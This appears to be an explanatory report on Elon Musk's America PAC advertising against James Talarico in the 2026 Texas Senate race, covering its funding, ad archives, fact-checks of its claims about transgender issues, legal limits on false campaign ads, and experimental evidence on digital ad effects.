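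Talarico's campaign spokesman, JT Ennis, replied that the campaign "has no control over contributions to any super PAC", which is what the law requires. Ennis also said that Talarico was the only candidate in the race fighting to ban super PACs and tax billionaires. Talarico had said earlier that he would not "unilaterally disarm while Republicans play by their own rules", and that he welcomed billionaires who wanted higher taxes on themselves and less political influence.

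Using a legal advantage while campaigning to abolish it is not inconsistent, especially if the other side will use it anyway. The harder problem for Talarico is that he objected to Musk partly on the grounds that a rich man who pays for a campaign will expect something from the winner, and that objection applies to Hoffman too, whatever Hoffman thinks about taxes.

Musk's traceable money in the race was about 11 times Hoffman's. Talarico also depended less on Hoffman, his largest backer, than Paxton did on Musk. Talarico's campaign had raised far more than Hoffman gave, from donors subject to the legal limits on gifts to candidates. Musk's $158 million to Texas PAC alone was more than four times what Paxton's campaign had raised.

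## Ad archives: what the ads said and whom they reached

America PAC's best-documented Texas ads are two videos from early September 2026. Both accused Talarico of voting to let men play women's sports, and one added that he had voted for "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids". AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, has copies of the group's ads against him, and reporters quoted from both scripts. Later ads and mailers are much less well documented, even though America PAC reported most of its Texas spending after these videos came out.

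### The September videos

One 15-second video shows a transgender athlete dunking on women. According to Wheeler's *Elon Musk’s PAC Reignites Culture War Fight In Battleground Races*, it opens with the question "Tired of grown men dunking on female athletes?" The charge about Talarico's vote follows, and the ad closes with "Not fair. Not safe. Not Texas."

In the other video, a narrator first says that Talarico "believes there are six genders", as quoted in The Advocate's *Elon Musk’s PAC makes transgender people its multi-million-dollar midterm target*, and then discusses his votes on sports and surgery. Talarico's original remark was about biological sexes. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, also changed "sexes" to "genders" when he mocked the remark, The Texas Tribune reported.

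America PAC cited a March 2026 Fox News article for the surgery charge. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) compared the article with the ad in *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads*. They found that the article reported a vote against a bill to ban "sex change surgeries for children" but never mentioned taxpayer funding.

Legum and colleagues reported that America PAC spent more than $500,000 on ads of this kind in Texas between September 5 and 21, over half of what it spent on them in five states. Legum (2026) counted $1.3 million in digital ads on transgender issues in *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico*, published on October 1. If the two counts cover the same kinds of ads, the group's daily spending on them at least doubled in late September.

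### Later ads, mailers and posts on X

America PAC was probably still using the theme in mid-October. In *Elon Musk's PAC Is Running This Banger of an Ad*, published on the conservative site RedState on October 12, Christoph (2026) praised an ad that the group was running in Texas and Ohio. RedState gave the piece the keywords "transgender issues" and "voting campaign", which suggests that the group had combined the attack with a call to vote.

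Another conservative site, Twitchy, was less impressed by a get-out-the-vote video from the group. *Elon Musk's PAC Misses the Mark With Its Get Out the Vote* (Brett T., 2026) criticized the video on October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas. It is unclear whether the group showed the video to Texans.

The September videos may be a small and unrepresentative part of what Texans eventually saw. *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that America PAC had disclosed spending more than $171 million on over 40 races by election day, and names Texas, Ohio and Michigan as the three states where the group concentrated on attacking the Democratic Senate candidate. In Ohio, Michigan and several House races, not all of its ads were about transgender issues. Some of the Michigan ads were about socialism. The group may also have broadened its message in Texas.

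The printed material from August is even harder to study, because the filings don't include its text. No public archive collects political mail the way Google and Meta collect online ads, so a mailer usually survives only if a recipient keeps or photographs it. It is unclear whether the August mailers mentioned transgender issues.

The group's posts on X are easier to find, but they are not ads, so they appear in neither the ad archives nor the spending reports. Hammann counted four posts about Talarico in the first four days of September. They accused him of "running from his radical past" and of posing as a moderate "to trick Texas voters into electing him". ABC57 described earlier posts that called his views out of touch with the state. Talarico had said that he regretted some of his old statements, but saying so would do him little good if voters believed his moderation was an act.

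### What the archives record

On YouTube and other Google platforms, political advertisers can choose their audience only by age, gender and location, down to the postal code. Google's archive lists those choices for each ad and gives a range for what the ad cost. Advertisers can't target by political affiliation, race or religion, so America PAC couldn't limit an ad to Republicans, but it could choose heavily Republican postal codes.

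Facebook and Instagram give advertisers more control because Meta, which owns both, lets them upload a list of people to reach. America PAC did this in August for voter registration ads in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire, according to an NBC News review of Meta's data quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Begins Pouring Money Into the Midterms* (2026). Meta's public Ad Library can show that an advertiser used a list, but not who was on it.

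The library also estimates an ad's impressions, the number of times it appeared on a screen. Impressions overstate the ad's audience, since one person may see the same ad ten times.

AdImpact covers more media than Google or Meta, but it is a commercial service, and its spending figures by medium are estimates. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that analyses AdImpact's data, explains that "digital" means Meta, Google, Snapchat and X, while "connected TV" covers streaming services and apps on smart televisions, including the YouTube app. The same YouTube ad could therefore count as digital on a phone and as connected TV on a smart television.

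Legum describes America PAC's ads as digital and MAGA Inc.'s as streaming. If he used AdImpact's categories, which separate the two, his $1.3 million count leaves out any money America PAC spent on connected TV. That may have been a lot, since advertisers in House, Senate and governor's races up to August 9 spent 26% of their money on connected TV and 14% on digital platforms.

Research on ad content has a similar gap. The Wesleyan Media Project recorded which issues came up in ads on local broadcast television but did not do so for digital or connected TV ads, so its analysis would have missed America PAC's attack videos.

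### Turnout or persuasion?

In July, America PAC's spokesman confirmed on the record the group's plan to turn out Republicans, according to *Musk’s America PAC plans $100 million-plus effort to boost Republican turnout* (Ulmer and Kopecki, 2026). Texas was not yet a firm part of the plan. *Elon Musk readies major midterm investment for Republicans ahead of November* (ABC News, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that listed Senate races in Alaska, Iowa, Maine, Michigan and Ohio, and said the group was still discussing Texas and North Carolina. Three weeks later, America PAC was spending more on Texas than on any other race.

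When the attack videos appeared, Axios described them as part of the same turnout operation rather than "a traditional persuasion campaign". It also said the choice of subject looked odd because voters were angry about high prices and the Iran war, and most named the economy as their main concern, while transgender issues "barely register".

The choice makes more sense if the ads were meant to raise turnout, because a survey of all voters is a poor guide to what would move a Republican who was thinking of staying home. High prices were also an awkward subject for the party that held the White House and Congress, and Republicans remembered that Trump's campaign had run ads on transgender issues against Kamala Harris in 2024 and won.

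The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, drew the opposite lesson from 2024. Its post-election poll found that 64% of voters recalled seeing an anti-transgender ad, but only 4% named opposition to transgender health care or sports participation as an issue that motivated their vote. This is reason to doubt that the subject mattered to most voters. But people sometimes misjudge what motivated them, and a turnout campaign can succeed in a close race by moving very few people.

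Another, simpler explanation is that Musk cares about the subject. He has attacked transgender policies for years and has an estranged transgender daughter. Axios and The Advocate both mention this, but neither shows that he chose the theme himself.

The scripts give mixed support to the turnout account. America PAC's 30-second Ohio ad begins "Just two years ago, we fired Sherrod Brown", wording suited to people who had already voted against him, and ends by telling them to "make sure you vote this year". Neither Texas script, as quoted, includes a call to vote. Both would have worked about as well on undecided voters as on Republicans who needed encouragement to vote, and Wheeler credits the 2024 ads with persuading the first group and turning out the second.

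Data on who saw the ads would be better evidence, but it is unclear which ages, sexes or parts of Texas the two videos reached, or how often they appeared. The best clues therefore come from elsewhere. The August registration ads used lists of people, as a turnout campaign would. For Texas, the group could have built a list of people who voted in 2024 but skipped 2022. It would have had to guess their politics, for instance from the primaries they had voted in, because Texans don't register by party.

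America PAC also targeted ads by age and sex in 2024. Google's data showed that it aimed a YouTube ad called "American Badass" at men aged 18 to 34 in North Carolina, Fortune (2024) reported. The same ad appeared more than 1.5 million times to men of that age in Arizona. Young men often skip midterms, so a similar audience for the basketball ad would fit the turnout account much better than an audience of all adults across Texas. Anyone with Google's entries for the Texas ads could check whom they targeted, except for the streaming versions.

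### The same ads in other states

The Texas ads followed a national script. Axios listed four targets in the first wave: Talarico, Brown, Josh Turek in Iowa and Mary Peltola in Alaska. Legum and colleagues also counted spending on such ads in Michigan. In at least three of the states, America PAC made almost the same charge about surgery for minors but cited a different kind of evidence in each.

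| State | Charge | What America PAC cited |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Talarico voted for "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids" | A news article about his vote against a ban |
| Ohio | Brown "backed taxpayer-funded sex changes on children" | A 2023 interview about a bill to make such care a felony |
| Iowa | Turek "voted to spend our tax dollars on sex change surgeries for children" | His 2025 vote against a health budget that barred Medicaid from paying for such surgery |

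The Iowa citation is the most closely connected to public money, since the budget did restrict Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. But the restriction covered patients of every age, and the bill did not mention minors. In Ohio, Brown had said only that a child's health care was a matter for the child, the family and their doctors. The group seems to have chosen the charge first and then searched each candidate's record for something to support it. All four campaigns in the first wave disputed the ads' claims about them.

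Later ads differed more from state to state. In Alaska the group said that Peltola "works for liberal billionaires", although Musk, himself a billionaire, provides almost all of the group's own funding. In Michigan it attacked Abdul El-Sayed as a socialist, and some of its ads there pressured individual viewers. "You haven't voted yet. We know," a narrator says in one, before warning that the neighbours will find out too. Ecarma treats this as manipulation. It is also much clearer evidence of a turnout campaign than anything in the two Texas scripts.

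### Texas PAC and MAGA Inc.

Transgender issues were not yet a major theme of Republican Senate advertising when America PAC began running ads about them. In the Wesleyan Media Project's analysis of broadcast ads up to August 2, 38% of pro-Republican airings in Senate races mentioned immigration. LGBTQ issues were outside the top 15 subjects, so fewer than 9% of airings mentioned them. Many of those ads ran in primaries, so the mix of subjects was likely to change in the autumn anyway.

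In Texas, the other groups first ran ads on different subjects. In late August, several of them bought television ads that mostly attacked Talarico's vote against a 2025 law barring buyers tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from purchasing land in the state. MAGA Inc.'s first ad, in September, praised Paxton's plans to double the child tax credit and give first-time homebuyers a $50,000 deduction.

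By the end of September the larger groups had moved heavily onto America PAC's subject. Legum estimated that Talarico's opponents had spent $37 million on transgender attacks since September 6:

| Group | Spending on these attacks | Main medium |
|---|---|---|
| Texas PAC | over $30 million | broadcast television |
| MAGA Inc. | over $4 million | streaming |
| America PAC | $1.3 million | digital |

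America PAC's share was about 3.5%. Several of the ads in this total used the phrase "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids", a claim that the fact-checker PolitiFact rated false when Texas PAC made it. A Texan who remembered the claim had most likely heard it from Texas PAC, so it is very difficult to separate any effect of America PAC's ads from that of its allies' ads.

The similarity doesn't show that America PAC set the theme. Paxton had been using Talarico's old remarks on gender since May. The groups may also have agreed on the theme, since Axios reported in July that America PAC would coordinate with other Republican groups. Texas PAC also had other messages. One of its ads, in Semblen's collection, praises Paxton for putting away "predators, traffickers, violent criminals".

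Texas PAC, not America PAC, ran the most extreme ad of the autumn on this subject. The video launched on Meta's platforms on September 29. In it, a woman who calls herself "a mom of five" accuses Talarico of wanting to jail parents who refuse to support surgery for their children. Legum found the ad in Meta's library and called the claim baseless. About two hours after he asked Texas PAC about it, the ad went inactive. It was not on the group's website or YouTube page, so without the library, people outside its target audience might not have noticed it.

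### AI-made material

Ecarma describes several ads in other states for which America PAC used AI-generated images and video. In Colorado, a Facebook ad showed Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate, holding a sign that called him a radical. Fine print on the ad stated that the picture "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In Pennsylvania, the group used the same AI-made scenes of looted shops and rubbish-filled streets against two House candidates. One of the Michigan ads was an AI-made picture of a football player in a communist uniform. AI made such ads quick and cheap to produce, which probably helped the group cover so many races.

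None of these examples comes from Texas. It is unclear whether the group filmed the basketball scene or generated it.

The AI-generated versions of Talarico that Texans saw online came from advertisers other than America PAC. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading aloud posts that the real Talarico had written. In June Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released six AI-made ads, including one in which he wears a dress and sings about changing children's gender. Tuquero (2026) found that the six ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Paxton's campaign made its own ad, "King James", in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Bible. The Advocate called it a performance that the real Talarico never gave.

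Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not apply to anything that ran in September. No known America PAC ad in the race was about AI as a political issue.

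## Talarico's record and the fact-checks: were the claims true?

America PAC's claim that Talarico voted for "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids" was false. It referred to his 2023 vote against SB 14, a Texas bill that banned puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for gender transition in minors. The bill also barred public money for that care, but voting against that restriction is different from voting to spend the money. The group's claim about transgender athletes is better supported, because Talarico did vote against laws to keep them out of girls' and women's sports.

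The surgery claim is that Talarico voted for taxpayer-funded surgery on minors, which implies that he supported such surgery and wanted taxpayers to pay for it. The evidence on each of these points is different.

### What SB 14 did

The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 14*, prohibits doctors from helping patients under 18 transition by performing sterilizing operations or mastectomies, removing other healthy tissue, or prescribing puberty blockers or high doses of testosterone or oestrogen. The state medical board must revoke the licence of a doctor who breaks the ban. The attorney general, whose office Paxton held, can sue to enforce it.

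The ban still allows doctors to give puberty blockers to children whose puberty starts abnormally early, and to treat children with certain genetic disorders of sex development. Patients who had started the banned drugs before June 1, 2023, after at least 12 sessions of counselling or psychotherapy, could continue for a time but had to wean off them.

The law bars Medicaid and the state's child health plan from paying for the banned treatments. It also bars public money from going, even indirectly, to any doctor, hospital or medical school that provides or facilitates them. Under that wording, a hospital that broke the ban could also lose state support for unrelated work.

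The House gave the bill preliminary approval on May 12, 2023, by 92–48, though KRGV reported that several Democrats said they had voted for it by accident. The final House vote three days later was 87–56, with Talarico voting against. The Senate passed the bill 19–12, according to the certificate at the end of the bill. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of PolitiFact's check on the website Newsroom America, wrongly gives the Senate vote as 31–0, which would make Talarico's opposition look much more unusual than it was.

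### Did he support surgery on minors?

The best evidence for the ads' defenders is that Talarico voted against a bill that would ban these operations, and the bill's scope was publicly known. The Texas House's *House Journal* (2023) records that Julie Johnson, a Democrat, asked the bill's House sponsor, Tom Oliverson, whether it would end all access to hormones, puberty blockers and surgery for transgender youth. He answered, "Under the age of 18, yes," before turning to the exceptions.

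At a Pride event in Pflugerville in 2023, Talarico also said the bill would deny "life-saving health care" to transgender youth. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *James Talarico Conveniently Comes Out Against Child Sex Changes* says he was referring to surgeries. *PolitiFact's 'Truth' Meter Mischief in Defending Trans-Booster Talarico in Texas* (Graham, 2026) reproduces a longer quotation from PolitiFact, which doesn't single out surgeries. Talarico was describing all the care the bill would ban, which included puberty blockers and hormones as well as surgery.

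But the ads left out Talarico's vote, before the House passed SB 14, for an amendment that would have reduced the bill to a ban on surgery. Legum and colleagues found this vote, and FactCheck.org's *Republican Ads Distort the Facts in Claiming Democratic Support for ‘Sex Changes’* (2026) also reports it. If the amendment had passed and nothing else had changed, Texas would have outlawed gender-transition surgery for minors and left the other treatments legal.

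The vote is only moderate evidence of what Talarico thought about surgery. Legislators who oppose a bill often vote for any amendment that would weaken it, even if they would also oppose the weakened bill. PolitiFact found that Talarico voted for all 18 unsuccessful Democratic amendments, which fits that pattern. He might still have voted against a bill that banned only surgery.

Texas Impact's *Transcript of the House Floor Debate of SB14* (2023) lists 19 amendments from the bill's opponents, a slightly different count. According to the transcript, the only successful amendment was a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. That clause came from the bill's sponsor, so it is probably the nineteenth amendment.

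Talarico also proposed a provision that would have cancelled the law if the state's health commission found "high-quality, long-term studies" showing that the treatments were effective and safe. He was replying to Oliverson, who had opened the debate by saying that no high-quality evidence showed that the treatments helped children overcome gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity. The provision covered surgery as well as drugs, so in 2023 Talarico seems to have been open to surgery for minors if good evidence for it appeared, which is a weaker position than supporting it.

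By 2026 his position was much clearer. In June he told Dan Cogdell, a Houston lawyer who hosts a podcast, "I oppose gender reassignment surgeries for minors." In September, Fox News asked whether he would support a nationwide ban on them, and he said, "Absolutely." America PAC's attack ads began between the two statements, about three months after the first.

A voter could reasonably doubt a position that Talarico first stated so plainly during a Senate campaign. His critics also pointed out that it was narrow. The Daily Wire quoted Terry Schilling, whose group ran ads on transgender issues in 2024, as saying that Talarico had left himself room to support puberty blockers and hormones. That is a fair reading of what Talarico said, but it concerns drugs and doesn't support the claim that he favoured surgery.

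### Was the bill "overly broad"?

Talarico said he opposed SB 14 because it was "overly broad". His campaign told The Advocate that the law could also affect children with "rare genetic diseases that have nothing to do with being transgender". That claim is hard to accept as stated, because the law bans only treatment meant to help a child transition and has a separate exception for several genetic disorders.

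The campaign's worry makes more sense as a prediction about how doctors would behave. A doctor who misjudges what the law bans loses the right to practise, so some may avoid giving hormones even to patients whom the law doesn't cover. Julie Johnson raised a related problem in the debate when she asked about children who need hormones after high-dose chemotherapy. Oliverson first said he was "not advised", then answered that restoring a child's normal hormones was different from what the bill banned. The Texas Tribune later said in a headline that the ban had compromised treatment for others, which suggests the concern had some basis.

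SB 14 also banned puberty blockers and hormones, which is a simpler reason for calling it too broad. Talarico had said the bill would take away life-saving care, and on that view a ban on surgery alone would have been far less objectionable. His vote against the bill is poor evidence of his position on surgery, because he had another reason to oppose it.

### Did he vote for public funding?

SB 14 restricted public money, so Talarico's vote against the bill was also a vote against that restriction. This is the most important fact in the ads' favour. Graham, the executive editor of NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticizes the news media, relied on it when he argued that Texas PAC's version of the claim was "at least Mostly True".

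However, defeating the bill would not have made Texas Medicaid pay for surgery. Legum and colleagues point out that the programme already refused to cover "sex change operations" for both adults and children before SB 14 passed. For those operations, the new Medicaid rule repeated an existing restriction.

That older rule may not have covered everything. It is unclear whether Texas Medicaid paid for puberty blockers or hormones for transgender minors before 2023, or how much other public money went to hospitals that provided them. If the state paid for such care, Talarico voted to leave that funding in place. It is also unclear whether the surgery-only amendment would have kept the ban on public money. If so, he voted for a ban on the spending that America PAC accused him of supporting.

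Another 2023 bill, SB 1029, dealt more directly with the subject, covering public funding for gender transition and its coverage under government health plans. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists it as dead after its referral to the State Affairs committee on May 6, so Talarico apparently never got to vote on it in the full House. Legum wrote in October that Talarico had never voted for taxpayer-funded sex changes on children.

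America PAC could have accurately said that Talarico voted against a bill to ban public money for gender-transition treatment of minors, though that would have left out his reasons. It instead presented his vote against the ban as a vote for the funding. In Alaska, a group linked to MAGA Inc. did describe a vote against a ban, saying in an ad that Mary Peltola "voted against prohibiting taxpayer funded sex changes for minors". FactCheck.org still found problems with the evidence for that claim. One of the votes the ad cited was against a defence spending bill, which Peltola opposed because of an amendment on abortion access.

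### What the fact-checkers judged

PolitiFact's "False" rating of September 24 was for a Texas PAC ad, not one of America PAC's. The Texas PAC ad said that Talarico "supported using taxpayer dollars for sex change surgeries on young children". America PAC's wording differs in ways that affect how far the rating applies:

- **"Voted for" instead of "supported".** This makes America PAC's claim easier to disprove. A politician can support something without ever voting on it, but a claim about a vote needs a vote.
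- **"Sex changes" instead of "sex change surgeries".** This makes the claim vaguer. When PolitiFact checked a similar ad in Iowa, it noted that "sex change" is not a standard medical term. The Republican campaign behind that ad said it wasn't referring to surgery, although the video showed surgeons at work.
- **"Kids" instead of "young children".** PolitiFact noted that no medical guidelines support these operations for young children. That is a weaker objection to an ad about "kids", a word that can include 17-year-olds.

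America PAC could therefore argue that it meant puberty blockers and hormones, which Talarico had defended. But most people who hear "sex changes" probably think of surgery, and the article the group cited described SB 14 as a bill to ban "sex change surgeries". Even under the broader meaning, he had not voted for taxpayers to fund the treatment. PolitiFact's main objection applies to both ads.

Some of PolitiFact's other points are less relevant to either claim. It noted that surgery for minors is extremely rare and that medical care for transgender minors requires a parent's consent. Legum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Harvard researchers that found "little to no utilization" of such surgery by transgender minors in the United States. This is a good reason to think the ads exaggerated the issue's importance, but a politician could support the surgery even though it is rare.

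Graham also objected to PolitiFact's use of the phrase "gender-affirming", and he treated Talarico's admiring remarks about transgender children as evidence of his position. Those remarks make it more likely that Talarico would defend medical care for transgender children in general, but he still didn't cast the vote at issue.

On October 12, FactCheck.org reached much the same conclusion as PolitiFact, calling the evidence for such claims in Ohio, Texas and Alaska "flawed". It too examined Texas PAC's wording. Legum and colleagues are openly critical of Musk, but they checked America PAC's own ad, and both fact-checkers' accounts of SB 14 support their finding.

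The claim was common well beyond Texas. FactCheck.org searched AdImpact's database and found more than 200 ads since August 1 that contained the words "sex change". Advertisers had spent more than $100 million on them, over $77 million of it in Senate races. PBS described similar false claims in Iowa and in Florida's race for governor.

### The claims about athletes

The charge that Talarico voted to let men play women's sports distorts his record less. He did vote in the Texas House against Republican restrictions on transgender student-athletes, as Guo (2026) confirms in *In reversal, James Talarico says he opposes trans athletes in girls’ sports*. Paxton counted two such bills, probably the 2021 law on public schools and the 2023 law on colleges.

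If the House had rejected those bills, some transgender athletes could have played on teams the laws now bar them from. The effect in schools would have been small, because the state's school sports league already assigned athletes by the sex on their birth certificates, although it accepted amended ones. Still, "voted to let" describes a real consequence of Talarico's votes here, unlike in the surgery claim.

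"Men" is the more contentious word. Supporters of transgender athletes would call them women or girls, and fact-checking can't settle that dispute. The phrase "grown men" in the basketball video is a hostile description of adult transgender women in college sport. It is wrong when applied to the law on public schools, because most of the athletes there are children.

Talarico had also defended his votes on principle. He said the restrictions would lead the government to "police people's private parts", and he compared the arguments for them with those once used to keep Black athletes out of professional sport. His position then changed in stages, all of which Guo records:

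| When | What Talarico or his campaign said |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Some things are more important than perfectly fair competition in sports" |
| January 2026 | Some rules would exclude transgender athletes |
| August 2026 | A spokesman said he opposed them in girls' sports "when it jeopardizes safety or fairness" |
| September 9, 2026 | He said much the same himself on Fox News |

Earlier in the campaign he had also said that local school and sports officials should decide who could play. Even the September statement is conditional. It leaves open who would judge whether a particular athlete made a sport unsafe or unfair, and how often the answer would be yes.

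Paxton called Talarico's change of position the latest of his "flip-flops", and on this subject the criticism is reasonable. Talarico's past votes are useful evidence of how he might vote as a senator, so America PAC was entitled to remind Texans of them after he changed his mind. The same charge can be much weaker against another candidate. For example, PBS called an Ohio ad that tied Sherrod Brown to "boys in girls' sports" a false attack.

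America PAC's line that Talarico "believes there are six genders" came from a 2021 remark about six sexes. Asked in the September 9 interview whether he still believed that, he said no, there were two, and a small percentage of people had genetic abnormalities. Even ignoring the switch from sexes to genders, the line was inaccurate from then on.

Talarico changed his policy on athletes, but on religion he regretted only his wording. At a CNN town hall in October, he said that "God is nonbinary" had been a deliberately provocative way of saying that God is beyond human categories such as gender. *Pro-Cruz PAC launches Spanish ad campaign against Talarico* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that explanation two days later, as another super PAC began using the clip in an ad aimed at Hispanic Christians.

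Musk's own claim that Talarico favoured open borders also lacks context. Paxton's campaign had used a clip of Talarico saying the southern border should have a welcome mat. The Dallas Observer judged the clip dishonest because it left out the end of the sentence, where he said there should also be a lock on the door.

### Why the ads could keep running

A week after PolitiFact's rating, Legum wrote that the ads were still running "on heavy rotation". No public authority had the job of stopping them. The FEC enforces rules on who paid for an ad and whether the payer coordinated with a candidate, but it doesn't judge whether an attack on a candidate's record is accurate.

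The First Amendment makes it very difficult for a government to police false campaign claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection just because they are false. Federal appeals courts later struck down Minnesota's and Ohio's laws against lies in campaigns.

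The Ohio case began with an accusation much like America PAC's. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards saying Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion". The group based the claim on his vote for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission under a law against false statements about candidates. The group challenged that law, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled it unconstitutional. The court was concerned, among other things, that a complaint shortly before an election could damage a speaker before anyone had properly settled the facts.

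A candidate can still sue for defamation, but must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) set that standard for public officials, and courts also apply it to candidates. America PAC could have argued that it sincerely read the SB 14 vote as support for public funding. Any judgment would also have come long after November 3.

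Television stations have more reason to be careful with ads from outside groups than with ads from candidates. Federal law forbids stations to censor a candidate's own ads and protects them from liability for what those ads contain. Stations may refuse a super PAC's ad, and a candidate can sue them for running a defamatory one, so campaigns often send them legal letters demanding that they drop such ads. Many of America PAC's ads ran online, where such letters have little effect because another federal law generally protects websites from liability for material that other people supply.

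That leaves the platforms' own rules. Google forbids false claims that could seriously undermine participation or trust in an election, such as a wrong voting date, but it doesn't try to check every claim about a politician's record. Meta used to reject ads that repeated claims its fact-checking partners, including PolitiFact, had rated false. Its fact-checking programme exempted politicians but not super PACs. Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025, so by the autumn of 2026 a "False" rating from PolitiFact no longer led it to reject an ad.

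Texas PAC's ad about jailing parents went offline soon after Legum asked about it, though it is unclear whether Texas PAC withdrew it or Meta took it down. The ad cited only a 2019 Houston Chronicle article about a bill on child custody disputes. At a hearing on that bill, Talarico had called it "abusive" to deny a child's gender identity, but the bill had nothing to do with surgery or criminal charges.

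## Experiments: what digital attack ads do to votes and turnout

Randomized tests of similar advertising suggest that America PAC's ads moved few votes. The closest comparison is a 2020 campaign that cost $8.9 million, a little less than the $9.4 million America PAC had reported spending against Talarico by October. That campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though it may have slightly raised turnout among its candidate's likely supporters and slightly lowered it among his opponent's. No test of ads about transgender issues seems to have been that large, and the smaller tests have produced conflicting results.

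Comparing Texans who saw the ads with Texans who didn't would be misleading, because America PAC chose who saw them. If it picked likely Republicans, those who saw the ads would have voted for Paxton more often even if the ads did nothing. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees the ads.

### The $8.9 million test

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) measured the effect of ads against Trump and for Joe Biden that Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, ran for eight months on Facebook, Instagram and the Outbrain network. Acronym selected voters in five battleground states who, according to statistical models, had no firm view of Trump and might or might not vote, and it withheld the ads from a random group of them. The researchers later checked turnout records for 1,711,547 people targeted with the ads and 287,735 in the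 control group.

Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjusting for past voting and other differences, the researchers estimated that the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Facebook showed ads an average of 754 times to each person it could identify from Acronym's list, so lack of exposure does not explain the result.

Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden (standard error 0.2) and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump (standard error 0.3). An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so the rise is borderline and the fall could easily be noise. The 0.7-point difference between the two changes is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036). Both changes would have helped Biden, so an attack campaign can gain votes without changing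 total turnout.

That gap warrants caution for two reasons. First, the researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of the people in the study. They switched to the Trump support score after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout. Second, the gap was 1.0 points in Biden's favour in early voting but 0.3 points in Trump's favour in election-day voting, so some of the effect may have been on when people voted rather than whether they did.

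If the same pattern held in Texas, America PAC's ads would have slightly raised turnout among people leaning towards Paxton and slightly lowered it among people leaning towards Talarico. But the campaigns differed in important ways:

- Acronym wanted to change minds, and from August 2020 it mostly promoted news stories. America PAC ran short attack videos as part of an effort to turn out Republicans.
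- Acronym advertised for eight months. America PAC reported most of its Texas spending in the last two months of the race, when, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, ads tend to have weaker effects.
- The analysis left out everyone over 55, because Acronym had lost part of its records. It can't show how older Texans would have responded.

Aggarwal and colleagues think digital ads might have a larger effect in an election that gets less attention than a presidential one, but they would still expect an effect of only about one percentage point. Texans saw plenty of political advertising in 2026, so there is little reason to expect a much larger effect there.

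### Taking the ads away

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that measured the effect of political ads by removing them for some users. It covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, some saw their usual political ads, while others saw non-political ads in their place. The average Facebook user who kept the political ads saw 132 of them, counting repeats.

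Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or donations. The results rule out an effect of more than about 0.7 percentage points on the share of people who said they had voted. (The paper gives this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but that appears to be a proportion.) The estimate based on official turnout records is much less precise, with a range of −3.2 to 1.3 points for the effect of seeing the ads.

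Allcott and colleagues also tested removing only the ads that were targeted using advertisers' own data, such as lists of people to reach. Removing those ads had no statistically significant effect after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. This counts against the idea that lists make political ads especially powerful. America PAC used such lists for its voter registration ads in other states.

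However, the experiment removed all political ads, not just attack ads. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users in the study saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Most people also saw ads mainly from the party they already supported. An experiment like this could miss the effect of a concentrated attack.

It also doesn't show that the ads were a waste of money. Facebook ads were cheap, costing about $25 per thousand appearances, so they could be worth buying even if each one had almost no effect. On the researchers' broader definition of a presidential ad, the results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 but are compatible with any smaller gain. Net votes are the change in a candidate's lead, so a person who switches sides counts twice. An earlier estimate for television ads was six votes per $1,000.

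Most smaller trials are too imprecise to settle the question. One followed 5,842 people in Texas during the 2014 Republican primary for lieutenant governor. Allcott and colleagues calculate that its ads produced 0.7 votes per thousand appearances, with a standard error of 1.3. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized partisan digital ads by voting precinct and found that more than 1.1 million appearances had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

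There is also little evidence that registration ads like America PAC's work. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three field experiments in which the ads had no detectable effect on registration. The researchers had thought it might be easier to get people to register than to vote, because registering online can take less than five minutes.

### Changing people's minds

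The evidence is no more encouraging if America PAC also hoped to win over undecided voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points on a candidate's vote share (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

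Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by autumn most voters can rely on party labels and have already heard what they care to remember about the candidates. Campaign contact does seem to change votes in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. The explanation fits Texas well, because Paxton had been attacking Talarico's old remarks on gender since May.

Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or canvassing. Only two of the 29 estimates in the general-election average come from online ads, and their margins of error are about four and six points. Zero effect is therefore a best guess for online ads, based mainly on other kinds of contact.

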